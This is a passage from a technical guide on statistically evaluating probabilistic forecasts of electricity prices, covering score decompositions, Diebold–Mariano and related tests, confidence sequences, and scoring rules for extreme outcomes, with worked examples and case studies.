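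For price forecasts, the difficulty of an hour can be measured by the CRPS of a benchmark forecast that covers the whole period. If one supplier's forecasts start in January and another's in April, the evaluator can subtract the benchmark's CRPS from each supplier's, hour by hour, and compare the averages. But if the benchmark is poor in winter, the first supplier gets extra credit for the winter months. Once the suppliers have enough days in common, it is safer to compare them on those days alone.

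### Averages by hour, season and regime

Reporting only the overall average hides errors that offset each other. Suppose the true standard deviation of the price is €5 at night and €10 in the evening, but a forecaster states €10 at night and €7.80 in the evening. The forecaster's 90% intervals contain almost every night price but only 80% of evening prices. With equal numbers of each, overall coverage is the intended 90%.

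An evaluation should report the average score and coverage separately for each hour or block of hours, each season, and regimes such as high and low gas prices. It should also report the number of days in each group, because eight days of scores provide very little evidence about a forecast's quality.

For forecasts made of samples, a histogram of the outcomes' ranks gives a simple check of calibration. With nine simulated prices, the actual price can fall below all of them, above all of them or in one of the eight gaps between them, so it has ten possible ranks. If the simulations and the price are independent draws from the same distribution, each rank is equally likely. The histogram's shape has the same meaning as that of a PIT histogram.

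Over 365 evenings at 18:00, each rank should occur about 36.5 times, with a standard deviation of 5.7 if the days are independent. Counts of 30 or 43 are within normal variation, but counts of 60 in both the lowest and highest ranks would be strong evidence of overconfidence. A histogram of all 8,760 hours looks smoother, but it is less reliable than its size suggests because forecast errors within a day tend to be correlated. When the price equals one or more of the simulated values, as can happen when the price is exactly zero, the evaluator should choose at random among the tied ranks.

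### Separating a harder year from a worse forecaster

An average score can rise because the forecaster got worse or because prices got harder to predict. Splitting the average score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty helps tell these causes apart. For a yes-or-no event, the evaluator groups the cases by stated probability and compares each group's forecast with how often the event happened.

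Suppose a forecaster states a 10% chance of a negative price for each of 80 hours and a 50% chance for each of another 20. The price is negative in 4 of the 80 hours (5%) and 14 of the 20 (70%), which is 18% of all 100 hours.

- Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the group's frequency: 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.010.
- Discrimination is the average squared gap between the group's frequency and the overall frequency: 0.8 × 0.13² + 0.2 × 0.52² = 0.068.
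- Uncertainty is the Brier score of always stating the overall frequency: 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148.

The average Brier score is 0.010 − 0.068 + 0.148 = 0.090. The forecaster separates risky hours from safe ones well and would score slightly better by stating 5% and 70% instead.

The same split works for the CRPS, using the average scores of the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts, and the long-run distribution of prices issued as the forecast for every hour. Recalibration replaces each forecast with the distribution of prices that followed similar forecasts. Miscalibration is how much recalibration lowers the average score, discrimination is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts' average score is than that of the long-run distribution, and uncertainty is the average score of the long-run distribution.

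Suppose a forecaster knows the true mean each day but states a standard deviation of €20 throughout two years. In the calm year, the true standard deviation and the standard deviation of the daily means are both €10. In the volatile year, both are €20.

| | Calm year | Volatile year |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Discrimination | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Uncertainty | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Average CRPS (€/MWh) | 6.6 | 11.3 |
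| Skill score against the long-run distribution | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The average CRPS is much worse in the volatile year, even though the forecasts fit the prices better. All of the increase comes from the uncertainty component of the score, which depends only on the prices.

Estimating miscalibration and discrimination takes many cases in each group. If every hour had its own group, the recalibrated forecast would equal the outcome, so discrimination would look perfect and the split would attribute the entire average score to miscalibration. Small groups make both terms too large for the same reason. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the usual splits assume repeated forecasts of the same kind of event and are hard to apply to mixed topics or unequal weights. An evaluator of price forecasts can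 stay closer to that assumption by splitting the score for one market and one block of hours at a time, with groups wide enough to hold a few dozen days each.

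## Testing whether a difference in average scores is chance

Suppose forecaster B has a lower average score than forecaster A after a year of auctions. The evaluator still has to decide whether luck could explain B's lead. The standard tool is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It uses only the differences between the two forecasters' scores, so it works for point forecasts, quantiles and whole distributions.

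### The Diebold–Mariano test

The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the expected score difference is zero. For day-ahead prices, the test has five steps:

1. For each day t, add up the 24 hourly score differences, A minus B. Call the total Lₜ. One number per day avoids treating the 24 related hours as separate evidence.
2. Average the totals over the T days of the test period. Call the result L̄.
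3. Estimate the long-run variance V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …). Here γ₀ is the variance of the daily totals and γₖ is the covariance between totals k days apart.
4. Compute the statistic DM = L̄ / √(V/T), which is the average divided by its standard error.
5. Compare DM with the standard normal distribution. If the forecasters are equally good, DM lies outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

Daily averages give the same statistic as daily totals, because dividing by 24 shrinks L̄ and its standard error equally.

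Suppose the test period has 365 days, and the daily totals have a mean of €0.15 and a standard deviation of €2.00. If the days are independent, V is 4.00. If the correlation between neighbouring days is one third, and it falls to a third of its value with each further day of separation, V is 8.00, and the mean is estimated only as precisely as it would be from about 183 independent days.

| | Independent days | Autocorrelation doubles the variance |
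|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the mean | 0.105 | 0.148 |
| DM statistic | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | −0.06 to 0.36 | −0.14 to 0.44 |
| Days needed for 80% power | 1,400 | 2,800 |

The p-value is the chance of getting a statistic at least this far from zero if the forecasters are equally good. Neither p-value is below 0.05, so the evaluator can't rule out luck. This doesn't show that the forecasters are equal, because the interval includes a lead of €0.44 a day for B as well as a small lead for A. If B's true lead is €0.15 a day and the days are correlated, the test would need almost eight years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

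Step 3 is the hardest in practice. An evaluator can't estimate covariances at every gap, so the usual estimators stop after a few days and give less weight to longer gaps. This tends to make V too small, which makes the test reject too often. In the example, a common weighting scheme that stops after five days would give a V of 7.00 instead of 8.00, even if the evaluator knew every correlation exactly, and the statistic would be 1.08 instead of 1.01. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, note that the bias is larger when the dependence is strong and the sample is small.

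### What breaks the stationarity assumption

Diebold and Mariano assumed that the score differences are covariance stationary. This means that their mean is the same throughout the test period, and that the covariance between the differences on two days depends only on how far apart the days are. The forecasts and prices don't have to be stationary.

The earlier crisis example breaks this assumption, because A was better on normal days but B was so much better during the crisis that B led over the whole year. The DM statistic is 1.39 if the evaluator ignores autocorrelation, and falls to 0.51 if the evaluator includes covariances up to seven days apart, with declining weights. Yet the example contains no luck, so B was certainly better that year.

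The statistic is small because the test treats the crisis as random variation around a constant mean. That is reasonable for a question about many years but wrong for a question about the test year itself. More generally, changes in the expected difference over time inflate the estimate of V, so the test can miss real differences.

The test can also be unreliable in two other situations. If one forecaster is a crude benchmark, such as one that issues the same distribution every day, its errors can persist for months, which makes the score differences persistent too. If A's model is B's model plus one useless input, the two forecasts become almost identical as the models learn from more data. The score differences then shrink towards zero, and the normal distribution in step 5 may no longer apply.

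### Conditioning on what the forecaster knew

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed a test that doesn't require stationarity. Its null hypothesis is that the expected score difference, given everything known at the forecast origin, is zero every day (eₜ = 0 for every t, in the notation of the earlier section on averages). To test this, the evaluator chooses quantities known before the auction, such as the wind forecast, and checks whether they predict the score difference.

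Suppose the forecast is for calm weather on 292 days and for strong wind on the other 73. A is slightly better on calm days, B is clearly better on windy ones, and the differences cancel over the year. The standard deviation within each group is €2.00.

| | Calm days | Windy days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of days | 292 | 73 | 365 |
| Mean score difference, A minus B | −0.20 | +0.80 | 0.00 |
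| Contribution to the Giacomini–White statistic | 2.9 | 10.1 | 13.0 |

Each group contributes the square of its summed differences, divided by the sum of its squared differences. If the null hypothesis is true, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each group, and exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. A value of 13.0 has a p-value of 0.0015. The DM statistic for the same year is exactly zero.

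For day-ahead forecasts, this calculation needs no long-run variance. If the null hypothesis is true, nothing known yesterday predicts today's score difference, so the differences are uncorrelated from one day to the next. For forecasts several days ahead, the evaluator has to allow for correlation between overlapping forecasts.

The test helps an evaluator choose a forecaster for tomorrow. Giacomini and White (2003), in a draft with the same title, argued that existing tests did not necessarily help with this choice. In the example, a bidder would use B when the forecast is windy and A otherwise. The evaluator should fix the conditions before computing any scores, because someone who tries 20 irrelevant conditions will on average find one with a p-value below 0.05.

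Giacomini and White also compare complete forecasting methods, including how each one estimates its parameters. A large model that describes prices correctly can still forecast worse than a simpler one if there is too little data to estimate its parameters well. To keep this estimation error in the comparison, they assume that each method uses a limited window of past data. They also assume that the dependence between days fades as the days get further apart.

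*Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives a counterexample to the claim, made by Giacomini and White and later by Diebold, that a statistic of this kind approaches a normal distribution as the test period grows. In the counterexample, the forecasters are equally good by the test's own definition, but the statistic grows without limit. An earlier version of the paper, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2019), linked the failure to models whose parameters are estimated from a fixed window of observations.

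Suppose, to take a simplified case, that the evaluator fits both models once, to the same early data, and never refits them. A and B are equally good when averaged over all the early data that could have occurred, but the actual early data happened to suit B's model, which therefore leads by an average of €0.30 a day from then on. If the daily difference has a standard deviation of €2.00, the test statistic is about 2.9 after one year and 5.7 after four. The test rejects a true null hypothesis, and more data strengthen the rejection. Refitting on a window that moves forward each day avoids this particular problem, because every observation eventually drops out of the window.

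Zhu and Timmermann (2020) argue in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* that, in realistic settings, two forecasts almost never have exactly the same expected accuracy every day. The evaluator therefore learns little from rejecting this null hypothesis, and more from the sizes of the group averages, such as the €0.80 on windy days.

### A lead that changes hands

The evaluator may suspect that the lead changed during the test period without knowing why. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed the fluctuation test for this situation in 2010. The evaluator computes the average score difference over a moving window and divides each average by its standard error, using one estimate of the long-run variance for the whole test period. If the largest of these values, ignoring the sign, exceeds a critical value, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis that the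 forecasters are equally good throughout.

The critical value must be higher than 1.96 because the evaluator looks at many windows. With five separate 73-day windows, the chance that at least one test statistic exceeds 1.96 by chance is 23%. For a moving window that covers a fifth of the test period, the 5% critical value is about 3.2.

Suppose B leads by €1 a day in the first half of a year and A leads by €1 a day in the second half. The average difference over the year is almost zero, so the Diebold–Mariano test would show no significant difference. If the random daily variation in the difference is independent with a standard deviation of €2, the average over a 73-day window has a standard error of €0.23. A window inside either half would then have a test statistic of about 4.3 in absolute value, above the critical value.

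The test is less powerful in practice, because the change of leader also inflates the estimated variance. When that estimate includes covariances between days up to seven apart, the value falls from 4.3 to about 2.5, and the test does not detect the reversal. With three years of data, a reversal halfway through and a 219-day window, the value would be 4.3 again, so the fluctuation test suits long test periods. It is also meant for a completed period, and its critical value doesn't allow for an evaluator who keeps adding days until the result is significant.

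### Resampling blocks of days

Managers often want a skill score, such as "B is 4% better than A", with a margin of error. A skill score is one minus a ratio of two averages, so its standard error is harder to calculate than that of a difference. Pohle and colleagues estimate it with a bootstrap, which creates many artificial test periods by resampling the real one. Drawing single days at random would destroy the dependence between neighbouring days, so they use the moving block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive days:

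1. Choose a block length. Pohle and colleagues suggest taking the fourth root of the number of days, rounding it down and multiplying by three. For 365 days, this gives 12.
2. List every run of 12 consecutive days. There are 354.
3. Draw 31 of these blocks at random, with replacement, and join them. Drop the last seven days to leave 365. Each day keeps the scores of both forecasters for all 24 hours, so the dependence between hours and between forecasters is also preserved.
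4. Compute the skill score for this artificial year.
5. Repeat many times. The standard deviation of the results is the estimated standard error.

A skill score needs a natural zero, which the log score doesn't have, so the evaluator can apply the same method to the average difference in log scores instead.

### Twenty-four comparisons at once

An evaluator who reports a separate skill score for each hour makes 24 comparisons. If the hours were independent, the chance that all 24 of the usual 90% confidence intervals contain their true values would be 0.9²⁴, or 8%. Correlation between hours raises that chance, but not nearly to 90%.

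Simultaneous bands are sets of intervals that together contain all the true values with a stated probability. The Bonferroni band divides the permitted error probability among the comparisons. The margin is 1.64 standard errors for a single 90% interval and 2.87 for each of 24 intervals, which makes each one about 74% wider. The sup-t band uses the bootstrap to set the number of standard errors in the margin. The evaluator records the largest standardised error among the 24 skill scores in each artificial year, then uses the value that 90% of these largest errors stay below. Sup-t bands are narrower when the hours are closely related.

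Pohle and colleagues simulated 400 periods of scores and checked how often 90% bands for 24 skill scores contained all the true values. The columns show the correlation between scores in neighbouring periods.

| Type of band | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, block bootstrap | 88.6% | 87.4% | 81.2% |
| Sup-t, block bootstrap | 84.8% | 83.2% | 74.2% |
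| Separate intervals, block bootstrap | 24.7% | 20.4% | 16.0% |
| Bonferroni, periods treated as independent | 92.6% | 61.1% | 14.1% |
| Separate intervals, periods treated as independent | 26.7% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

Separate intervals have too little coverage even when the test periods are independent. Bands that ignore dependence between periods also have this problem when the dependence is strong. Even for a single skill score, ignoring a correlation of 0.6 reduces the coverage of a 90% interval to 57%. The Bonferroni band also covers less than 90% when the correlation is strong, because even the block bootstrap underestimates the variance. Pohle and colleagues recommend this band for time series because its extra width makes up for part of the shortfall.

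Their first case study compares two versions of an economic model over 116 quarters, from 1991 to 2019. One version has parameters that change over time, and the other keeps them constant. Both forecast US economic growth, inflation and the main interest rate up to eight quarters ahead. Under the energy score, the flexible version's forecast distributions were 6.2% better overall, with a 90% interval from −2.3% to 14.7%. Its point forecasts were 1.8% better, with an interval from −14.4% to 18%. A significance test would show only that neither difference is significant. The intervals show that the flexible version might be much better, and that its point forecasts might be much worse.

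The evidence is clearer for short horizons. One quarter ahead, the distributions were about 15% better, with a simultaneous band from 5.6% to 23.8%, and the improvement was significant up to three quarters ahead. Allowing for dependence between quarters roughly doubled the width of the separate intervals, and the simultaneous bands were considerably wider still, so an evaluator who used the narrowest intervals would have been far too confident.

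The second case study compares temperature forecasts for Europe in 2022. The benchmark is a set of physics-based simulations from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The competing forecasts come from Pangu-Weather, an AI model that produces only point forecasts, combined with one of two methods for turning them into distributions. EasyUQ estimates the spread from past forecasts and outcomes, and the other method adds random noise to the model's starting conditions.

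With EasyUQ, the AI model had a significantly better CRPS than the ECMWF forecast up to about 100 hours ahead and a significantly worse one beyond about 150 hours, with no significant difference in between. With random noise, the AI model was competitive only for the first 24 hours. Pohle and colleagues also mapped the skill at 35,200 grid points, but they treat the confidence bands there as exploratory because their theory doesn't cover so many comparisons from a single year.

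If the confidence intervals for two average scores don't overlap, the difference is significant, but it can also be significant when they do overlap. People often miss this when reading graphs of the intervals. When two price forecasters are scored on the same hours, most of the random variation in their scores is shared, so the separate intervals for their averages can overlap widely even when the interval for the difference excludes zero.

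### Checking the result every day

All the tests so far assume that the evaluator fixes the length of the test period in advance. Because new prices arrive every day, an evaluator may be tempted to stop as soon as the result is significant. Someone who runs a 5% test at ten equally spaced times and stops at the first rejection will reject a true null hypothesis about 19% of the time.

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated this behaviour realistically and found that commonly used tests at the 5% level had false rejection rates of up to 15%. Choe and Ramdas simulated two equally good forecasters and tested the difference continually. The share of runs with at least one false rejection passed 5% after roughly 100 steps for the Diebold–Mariano test and 1,000 steps for the Giacomini–White test, and it kept rising.

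Methods that remain valid under continual checking can be understood as bets. Suppose the null hypothesis is that forecaster A is at least as good as forecaster B. A sceptic starts with €1 and bets on B in each case. If the null hypothesis is true, the terms are fair or unfavourable, so the sceptic's expected wealth never exceeds €1 and, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore look every day, stop and reject the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches €20, and have a false rejection rate of at most 5%. The running wealth is called an e-process, and its value at any moment is an e-value.

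Take the earlier example in which A states a 20% chance of a negative price and B states 30%. Under the Brier score, A's penalty minus B's is +0.15 if the price is negative and −0.05 if it isn't. Henzi and Ziegel show that the valid bets multiply the sceptic's wealth by

1 + λ × (score difference) / 0.05,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets the size of the bet. The wealth is therefore multiplied by 1 + 3λ after a negative price and by 1 − λ otherwise. If the true chance is 25%, halfway between the two forecasts, the expected multiplier is 0.25(1 + 3λ) + 0.75(1 − λ) = 1, so the bet is fair. Below 25%, A is the better forecaster and the sceptic loses money on average.

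If the true chance is 30%, the sceptic's wealth grows fastest with λ = 0.067, which multiplies it by 1.20 after a negative price and by 0.933 otherwise. Turning €1 into €20 then takes about 470 independent cases on average.

This freedom to stop lowers the test's power. An ordinary one-sided 5% test with a fixed length needs about 520 cases to detect B's advantage 80% of the time. After the same number of cases, the sceptic will have reached €20 in about 70% of runs, and in fewer if the bet size is wrong. The loss can be small. When Choe and Ramdas simulated a forecaster who suddenly became better than another, the sequential methods detected the change almost as quickly as the two classical tests.

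### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is the matching tool for estimation, giving a new interval each day for the average conditional score difference. With 95% probability, every interval contains the true average as of its day. An ordinary 95% interval gives this guarantee only for one day chosen in advance.

Suppose that each day's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and let Sₜ be the total luck up to day t. The construction has three steps:

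1. For any fixed number λ, exp(λSₜ − λ²σ²t/2) behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with €1 and makes fair bets.
2. Nobody knows in advance which λ will work best, so the method averages this wealth over many values of λ. The average is also the wealth of a fair gambler, so it reaches 1/α with a probability of at most α.
3. Solving for the Sₜ at which this happens gives the margin of error for the average on day t:

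(σ/t) × √[(t + ρ) ln((t + ρ)/(α²ρ))].

The number ρ is fixed in advance and determines when the interval is tightest. With α = 0.05, setting ρ = 44 makes it tightest at about one year. If σ = €2, the margin after 365 days is then €0.32, compared with €0.21 for the ordinary interval. The freedom to check every day therefore makes the interval about 55% wider after a year and about twice as wide after 30 days.

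Choe and Ramdas prefer a version that estimates the variance from the data as they arrive. It requires a known limit on the score differences. Brier score differences always have one, and CRPS differences have one if the two forecasts are not too far apart. For unbounded scores, they offer an approximate version for large samples.

These intervals don't assume stationarity, and for day-ahead forecasts they don't need a long-run variance, because luck is uncorrelated between days. But they describe only the past. Choe and Ramdas stress that a forecaster who has been better on average won't necessarily be better in future, and that concluding they will be requires further assumptions.

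### Better on average or better at every step

Choe and Ramdas test whether one forecaster has been better on average. Henzi and Ziegel test the stronger null hypothesis that forecaster A was at least as good as forecaster B at every step, given what was known at the time. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that B was better at some step (see the section on averages).

Both pairs of researchers compared the same rain forecasts for four European airports, evaluated over roughly 2012 to 2016. Three statistical methods turned the ECMWF's simulations into probabilities of rain. The table shows the evidence that one method, isotonic distributional regression, gave better one-day-ahead forecasts than a simplified form of logistic regression. An e-value of 20 or more counts as strong evidence.

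| Airport | E-value: better on average (Choe and Ramdas) | E-value: better at some step (Henzi and Ziegel) |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels | over 100 | over 100 |
| Frankfurt | 1.3 | over 100 |
| London | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Zurich | 6.7 | 25.7 |

In Frankfurt, the isotonic method was almost certainly better at some point, but there is hardly any evidence that it was better on average. In Brussels, the confidence sequence first favoured it in 2012, was inconclusive from late 2012 to late 2015, and favoured it again from 2016. An evaluator who stopped at the first favourable result would have missed the three inconclusive years.

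The baseball study is much longer, with 25,165 major-league games. Choe and Ramdas use scores for which higher is better, so the signs here are reversed to make lower scores better, as with penalties. The table compares each forecaster's average Brier score with that of the Las Vegas betting odds.

| Forecaster | 95% interval for the extra penalty compared with Vegas |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.0006 to 0.0027 |
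| Each team's win percentage, adjusted by season | 0.0060 to 0.0098 |
| Always 50% | 0.0071 to 0.0112 |
| K29, an algorithm that uses only past results | 0.0091 to 0.0139 |

The e-value for Vegas against FiveThirtyEight was 2,979. If Vegas had never been ahead on average, the chance of ever reaching a value that high would be at most 1 in 2,979. But its lead was only about 0.0016, less than 1% of the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% always scores. With enough cases, a test can give very strong evidence of a difference that hardly matters, so evaluators should always report the size of the difference.

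### Which test fits which situation

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Two forecasters, a test period fixed in advance, and no sign that the lead changed | Diebold–Mariano test on daily totals, with a confidence interval |
| Choosing a forecaster for tomorrow using today's information | Giacomini–White test, with the conditions fixed in advance |
| A long, completed test period in which the lead may have changed hands | Fluctuation test |
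| Skill scores for many hours, horizons or markets | Bonferroni bands from a block bootstrap |
| Results that arrive daily, with no fixed end date | Confidence sequence for the average difference |
| Checking whether a new model ever improves on an established one | Henzi and Ziegel's e-process |

Henzi and Ziegel recommend their test mainly for that last situation, because a new method should at least be better some of the time. A company that wants to replace its current model also needs evidence that the new one is better on average.

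For a year of day-ahead prices, the Diebold–Mariano test on daily totals is a sensible default, along with a graph of the confidence sequence to show whether the lead was steady. The test can still mislead if a few extreme prices dominate the scores, which the next section covers. An evaluator who expects to check the results along the way should use the confidence sequence as the main test from the start. Switching to it after an ordinary test fails to reject is another way of trying tests until one rejects.

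## Judging forecasts of rare and extreme outcomes

People often judge forecasters by one memorable storm, crash or price spike. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, newspapers praised the few economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives these examples and a table of similar headlines. A power company makes the same mistake if it hires a forecaster for predicting that the price would jump to €900 one evening.

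A single case is weak evidence, and averaging over many extreme cases doesn't help if the evaluator leaves out all the ordinary ones.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose the price spikes above €200 on 10 of 100 winter evenings. A skilled forecaster gives a 40% chance of a spike on 20 cold, still evenings, and 8 of them have one. On the other 80 evenings, the same forecaster gives a 2.5% chance, and 2 have a spike. A second forecaster gives a 10% chance every evening, and an alarmist always gives 90%.

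| Forecaster | Average Brier score, 10 spike evenings | Average Brier score, all 100 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Always 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Always 90% | 0.01 | 0.73 |

The alarmist forecaster looks almost perfect on the spike evenings but is by far the worst over the whole winter, because its alarms on the other 90 evenings were false.

The Brier score is strictly proper, so the problem comes from the choice of cases. The evaluator scores only evenings when the price is above €200, so a forecaster gets the best score by always giving that event a probability of 1. The same problem arises when forecasters report whole distributions. Under the forecast N(80, 10²), the price has a 2.3% chance of exceeding €100. If only prices above €100 count, a forecaster who believes this gets the lowest expected penalty by putting all the probability above €100. Forecasters then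 have to choose between an honest forecast and a good score, which Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

In one simulation, three forecasters predict 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, where the available information explains a third of the variance. The perfect forecaster uses that information correctly. The unconditional forecaster ignores it and always issues the long-run distribution. The extremist uses it but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

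| Forecaster | Average CRPS, all outcomes | Average CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster on the largest outcomes only because those outcomes are hard to predict. If the available information explained nearly all the variation in outcomes, the perfect forecaster would score better on those cases too.

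Real data can give equally strange results. Lerch and colleagues scored four models of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. In roughly the tenth of quarters with the highest inflation, all four appeared to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter. The simplest model's CRPS was 0.157 four quarters ahead and 0.214 for the current quarter. Over all quarters, its scores were 0.187 and 0.167, so the forecast with more recent information was better, as one would expect.

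An evaluator can still select cases using forecasts made before the auction, such as evenings when a forecaster gave a spike at least a 30% chance.

### Weighting thresholds instead of cases

The remedy is to score every case and put the emphasis inside the score. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all price thresholds, so an evaluator can give more weight to the thresholds that matter. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed this threshold-weighted CRPS in 2011:

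twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² w(x) dx.

The weight w(x) is never negative, and the evaluator fixes it before seeing any outcomes. The score is proper because it is a weighted sum of proper scores. If w(x) is 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it, the integral starts at t. Replacing every value below t with t, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computing the ordinary CRPS gives the same score. This method works well with simulated prices.

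Take the wide forecast N(50, 10²) and the narrow forecast N(50, 5²) again, with a threshold of €60.

| Actual price | twCRPS, wide | twCRPS, narrow |
|---|---|---|
| €60 or less | 0.072 | 0.001 |
| €80 | 18.41 | 19.92 |

A quiet hour still affects the score, because the forecaster receives a small penalty for any probability placed above €60 when the price stays below it. When the price reaches €80, the wide forecast scores €1.50 better, which offsets its extra penalties from about 21 quiet hours. In the simulation, the threshold-weighted CRPS restored the correct ranking, with scores of 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist.

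Weighting a score towards extreme outcomes can change the conclusion. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of temperature forecasts by meteorologists and an automated system. The ordinary squared error showed no significant difference, but a version weighted towards extreme temperatures showed that the meteorologists predicted those better.

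*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI weather models with the ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model on forecasts from 2020. It scored all cases, about 20 million for each weather variable and horizon, whereas some earlier comparisons had scored such models only when an extreme occurred. Two of the AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking stayed largely the same even at record-breaking thresholds. All the models issue single numbers, which the study turned into distributions with a method fitted to the test data. The scores therefore measure how much information the forecasts contain, and a user who had to fit the distributions in advance would do somewhat worse.

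### Localising a score by censoring

de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, extended the idea to other proper scores and other regions, such as inflation within a central bank's target range. The evaluator fixes a region of interest and treats all outcomes outside it as a single result, "outside". The forecast's total probability of landing outside goes to that one result, and the evaluator then applies the original score. This is called censoring. For a single tail, censoring the CRPS gives the threshold-weighted CRPS.

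A common alternative, conditioning, keeps only the part of the forecast inside the region and rescales it to sum to 1. This throws away the forecast's probability of reaching the region. If forecaster A gives a 2% chance of a price above €200, forecaster B gives 10%, and their distributions have the same shape above €200, their conditional scores are identical in every hour. The censored log score is minus the logarithm of the density if the price is above €200, and minus the logarithm of the probability of "outside" otherwise. In a quiet hour, A scores 0.02 and B scores 0.11. In a spike, B's score is 1.61 lower than A's, because B gave the price five times the density. If the true chance is 10%, B's score is lower, and so better, by 0.084 on average.

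De Punder and colleagues compared six models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2022, focusing on large losses. They eliminated models until a test could no longer distinguish those that remained. For forecasts one day ahead, conditional scores left 2.4 times as many models on average as censored scores did. When the researchers added a separate score for the probability of a large loss, the ratio fell to 1.2. Most of censoring's advantage therefore seems to come from keeping that probability.

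Focusing on the tail does not necessarily make a test more powerful. Lerch and colleagues found little benefit, and a classical result explains why. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares their log scores over all outcomes, so ignoring the centre discards evidence. De Punder and colleagues prove a matching result for the tail, in which the most powerful test uses the censored log score. In their setting, the forecasts do not specify how prices are distributed outside the region, so outcomes there can only show how often the price stays out of it. A bidder who wants to know which model is right overall should use all the prices, while someone who only cares about prices above €200 needs the focused score, even if it takes longer to give an answer.

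The focused score also has a weakness when the threshold is very high. If no price in the test period exceeds the threshold, the forecaster who gave the least probability to high prices wins automatically. Suppose the wide forecast N(50, 10²) is correct and the threshold is €80. There is a 51% chance that no price in 500 independent hours exceeds €80, in which case the narrow forecast wins. Lerch and colleagues simulated 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and found that, as they raised the threshold, tests increasingly favoured the forecast whose tail was too thin.

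### The number of exceedances is the sample size

Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, shows that the same problem affects the pinball loss, the interval score and the scores that banks use for large losses. Suppose the true distribution of the price is N(50, 10²). Forecaster B states the correct 97.5% quantile, €69.60, and forecaster A states €65. If the price is €65 or less, A's pinball loss is always lower by 0.025 × 4.60, or €0.115. Both forecasts are public before the auction, so everyone knows this difference in advance, and only a price above €65 can change it. If the price is above €69.60, B's loss is lower by 0.975 × 4.60, or €4.485, which cancels the lead A gains over 39 hours with prices of €65 or less.

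B is the better forecaster, with an expected loss €0.084 lower, but all the evidence for this comes from exceedances, cases where the outcome falls beyond at least one of the forecasts. Coelho therefore treats the number of exceedances as the effective sample size. At the 97.5% level, a calibrated forecaster has about six exceedances in 250 days, the usual period for checking a bank's risk model. A comparison of 99% intervals over 10,000 cases depends on little more than a hundred exceedances.

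Coelho proves that no test can distinguish certain pairs of forecasts without a minimum number of exceedances, and that this minimum doesn't shrink as the level becomes more extreme. The number of cases needed therefore grows in inverse proportion to the exceedance rate. In simulations, Coelho compared the correct central interval of a normal distribution with one that was too narrow. At every level from 80% to 99.5%, a confidence sequence built for tail scores needed a median of 191 to 237 misses to detect the error. If misses occur at about the stated rate, 200 misses take 1,000 cases for an 80% interval and 20,000 for a 99% interval.

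### Why the Diebold–Mariano test favours the less cautious forecaster

When there are few exceedances, nearly all the score differences are small and favour the forecaster with the narrower interval or the less extreme quantile, so their average favours that forecaster too. The Diebold–Mariano statistic divides this average by its estimated standard error, which is too small because few of the large differences that would increase it have occurred yet. If there are no exceedances and the gap between the forecasts is constant, every difference is identical, so the estimated standard error is zero and the statistic is infinite.

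Coelho measured the effect by simulating two forecasters with equal expected interval scores, so a two-sided 5% test should favour each 2.5% of the time. With 99% intervals and 250 cases, the test favoured the narrower interval in 12.0% of runs when outcomes were normal and in 18.6% when they had heavy tails. It never favoured the wider interval in more than 2.8% of runs. The test favoured the narrower interval more than twice as often as it should have in every design with fewer than 25 expected misses, and in some heavy-tailed designs with up to 63.

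Two standard small-sample corrections barely helped, because they adjust the standard error, while the problem is the lopsided distribution of the score differences. Bootstrapping the statistic, which doesn't assume that it is normal, helped much more and kept the error rate at or below 3.6% in every design except the one with the fewest misses, where it was 6.4%.

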